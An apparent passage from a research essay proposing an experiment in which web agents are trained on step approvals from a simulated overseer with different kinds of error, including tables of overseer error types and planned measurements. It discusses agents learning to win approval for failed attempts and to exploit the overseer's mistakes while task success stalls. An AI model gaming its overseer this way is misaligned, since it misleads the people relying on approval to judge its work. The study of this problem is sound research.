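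*CodeTracer* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents that fail at similar coding tasks just need more steps. GPT-5 solved 38.7% of the tasks within 10 steps and 47.1% within 40, but no more than that even with a limit of 150 or above. Qwen3-Coder rose from 28.9% at 40 steps to 32.1% at the highest limits, while processing more than twice as much text. Extra steps helped agents that hadn't had time to explore, but rarely helped those that had settled on a wrong idea. Some of the agents had probably stopped before reaching the limit, so raising it couldn't have helped them.

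### Why labels of finished agents can't settle the dispute

Researchers could use the attempts they already have to count how often a web agent that loops still succeeds, and to label mistakes that agents undid in failed attempts. They could also restart agents after side effects to find out which side effects made the task impossible to finish, and ask judges to score single steps instead of whole attempts.

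None of this would show what an agent learns from the judges' approval, because training changes the agent's mistakes. A judge that approves 13% of failed attempts might approve nearly all the failures of an agent trained to win its approval. Training could also make some mistakes less common. Half of the attempts in *AgentRewardBench* contained a loop, but an agent might rarely loop after an overseer had rejected a few thousand of its repeat visits to the same page.

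### The missing experiment

A direct test would train web agents on step approvals with known errors, then measure whether they complete their tasks and recover from wrong steps. The nearest precedents are Lim and colleagues' phone agent and the learned overseer that Heath used in a grid world. Neither study compared different kinds of overseer mistake at the same error rate.

Websites like those of Chung and colleagues would suit the experiment, because a program could work out the shortest remaining route after every click. The first version should use tasks that name the right item, so the agent never needs to open a wrong page to find it. To study dead ends, the experimenters would also have to add actions with lasting effects, such as cancelling a reservation.

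A program could play the overseer and approve each step that shortens the route. Separate groups of agents would then train with different errors:

| How the overseer errs | What the group would test |
|---|---|
| Never | How well approval training can work on these tasks |
| Reverses 10% of its judgements, drawn afresh each time | Lapses of attention |
| Always misjudges a random 10% of the possible steps | Persistent errors without a pattern |
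| Approves every click that looks like preparation | A mistaken belief about how to do the task |
| Errs only after the agent has taken a wrong step | Bad advice when the agent needs to recover |

In every group except the first, the overseer should misjudge the same share of the untrained agent's steps. Otherwise a difference between groups might come from the number of errors instead of their kind. Training should be myopic and last until the group with the perfect overseer stops improving.

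The group with the mistaken belief should train twice, once with an overseer who sees only the current page and once with one who remembers the attempt and approves each kind of preparation only once. The agent should see its history in both cases. This would test Shah's assumption that an overseer who knows the history won't immediately repeat a mistake. Training another group only on outcomes would address the comparison he left open.

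After training, the experimenters would measure success under both a tight and a generous step limit, to tell inefficient agents from ones stuck in a loop. To measure recovery, they would insert the same wrong clicks into every agent's attempts and let the agent continue from there. Comparing how agents recover from their own mistakes would be misleading, since a well-trained agent may make only the mistakes that are hardest to recover from. About 350 inserted mistakes per group would normally be enough to tell a recovery rate of 60% from one of 70%. Each group would also need several training runs, because two agents trained the same way can turn out differently.

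If Shah's reply is right, agents whose overseer has lapses of attention will complete almost as many tasks as those with a perfect overseer, but take more steps. If Kokotajlo's objection is right, approval will rise during training while success stays flat or falls, most likely in the group whose overseer has a mistaken belief. The experimenters should therefore record the share of each agent's steps that its overseer wrongly approves. If that share grows throughout training, the agent is learning the overseer's mistakes.

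A simulated overseer can't show which of these mistakes people make. To find out, the experimenters could ask people to judge clicks whose right answer the program knows, and show them the same clicks again a few weeks later. The mistakes that people repeat are probably persistent errors. At 15 seconds per click, three people could each judge 20,000 clicks in a total of 250 hours, less than a third of the time that went into *OSReward*. An approval model trained on their judgements could then oversee one more group of agents, which would learn from real human mistakes.
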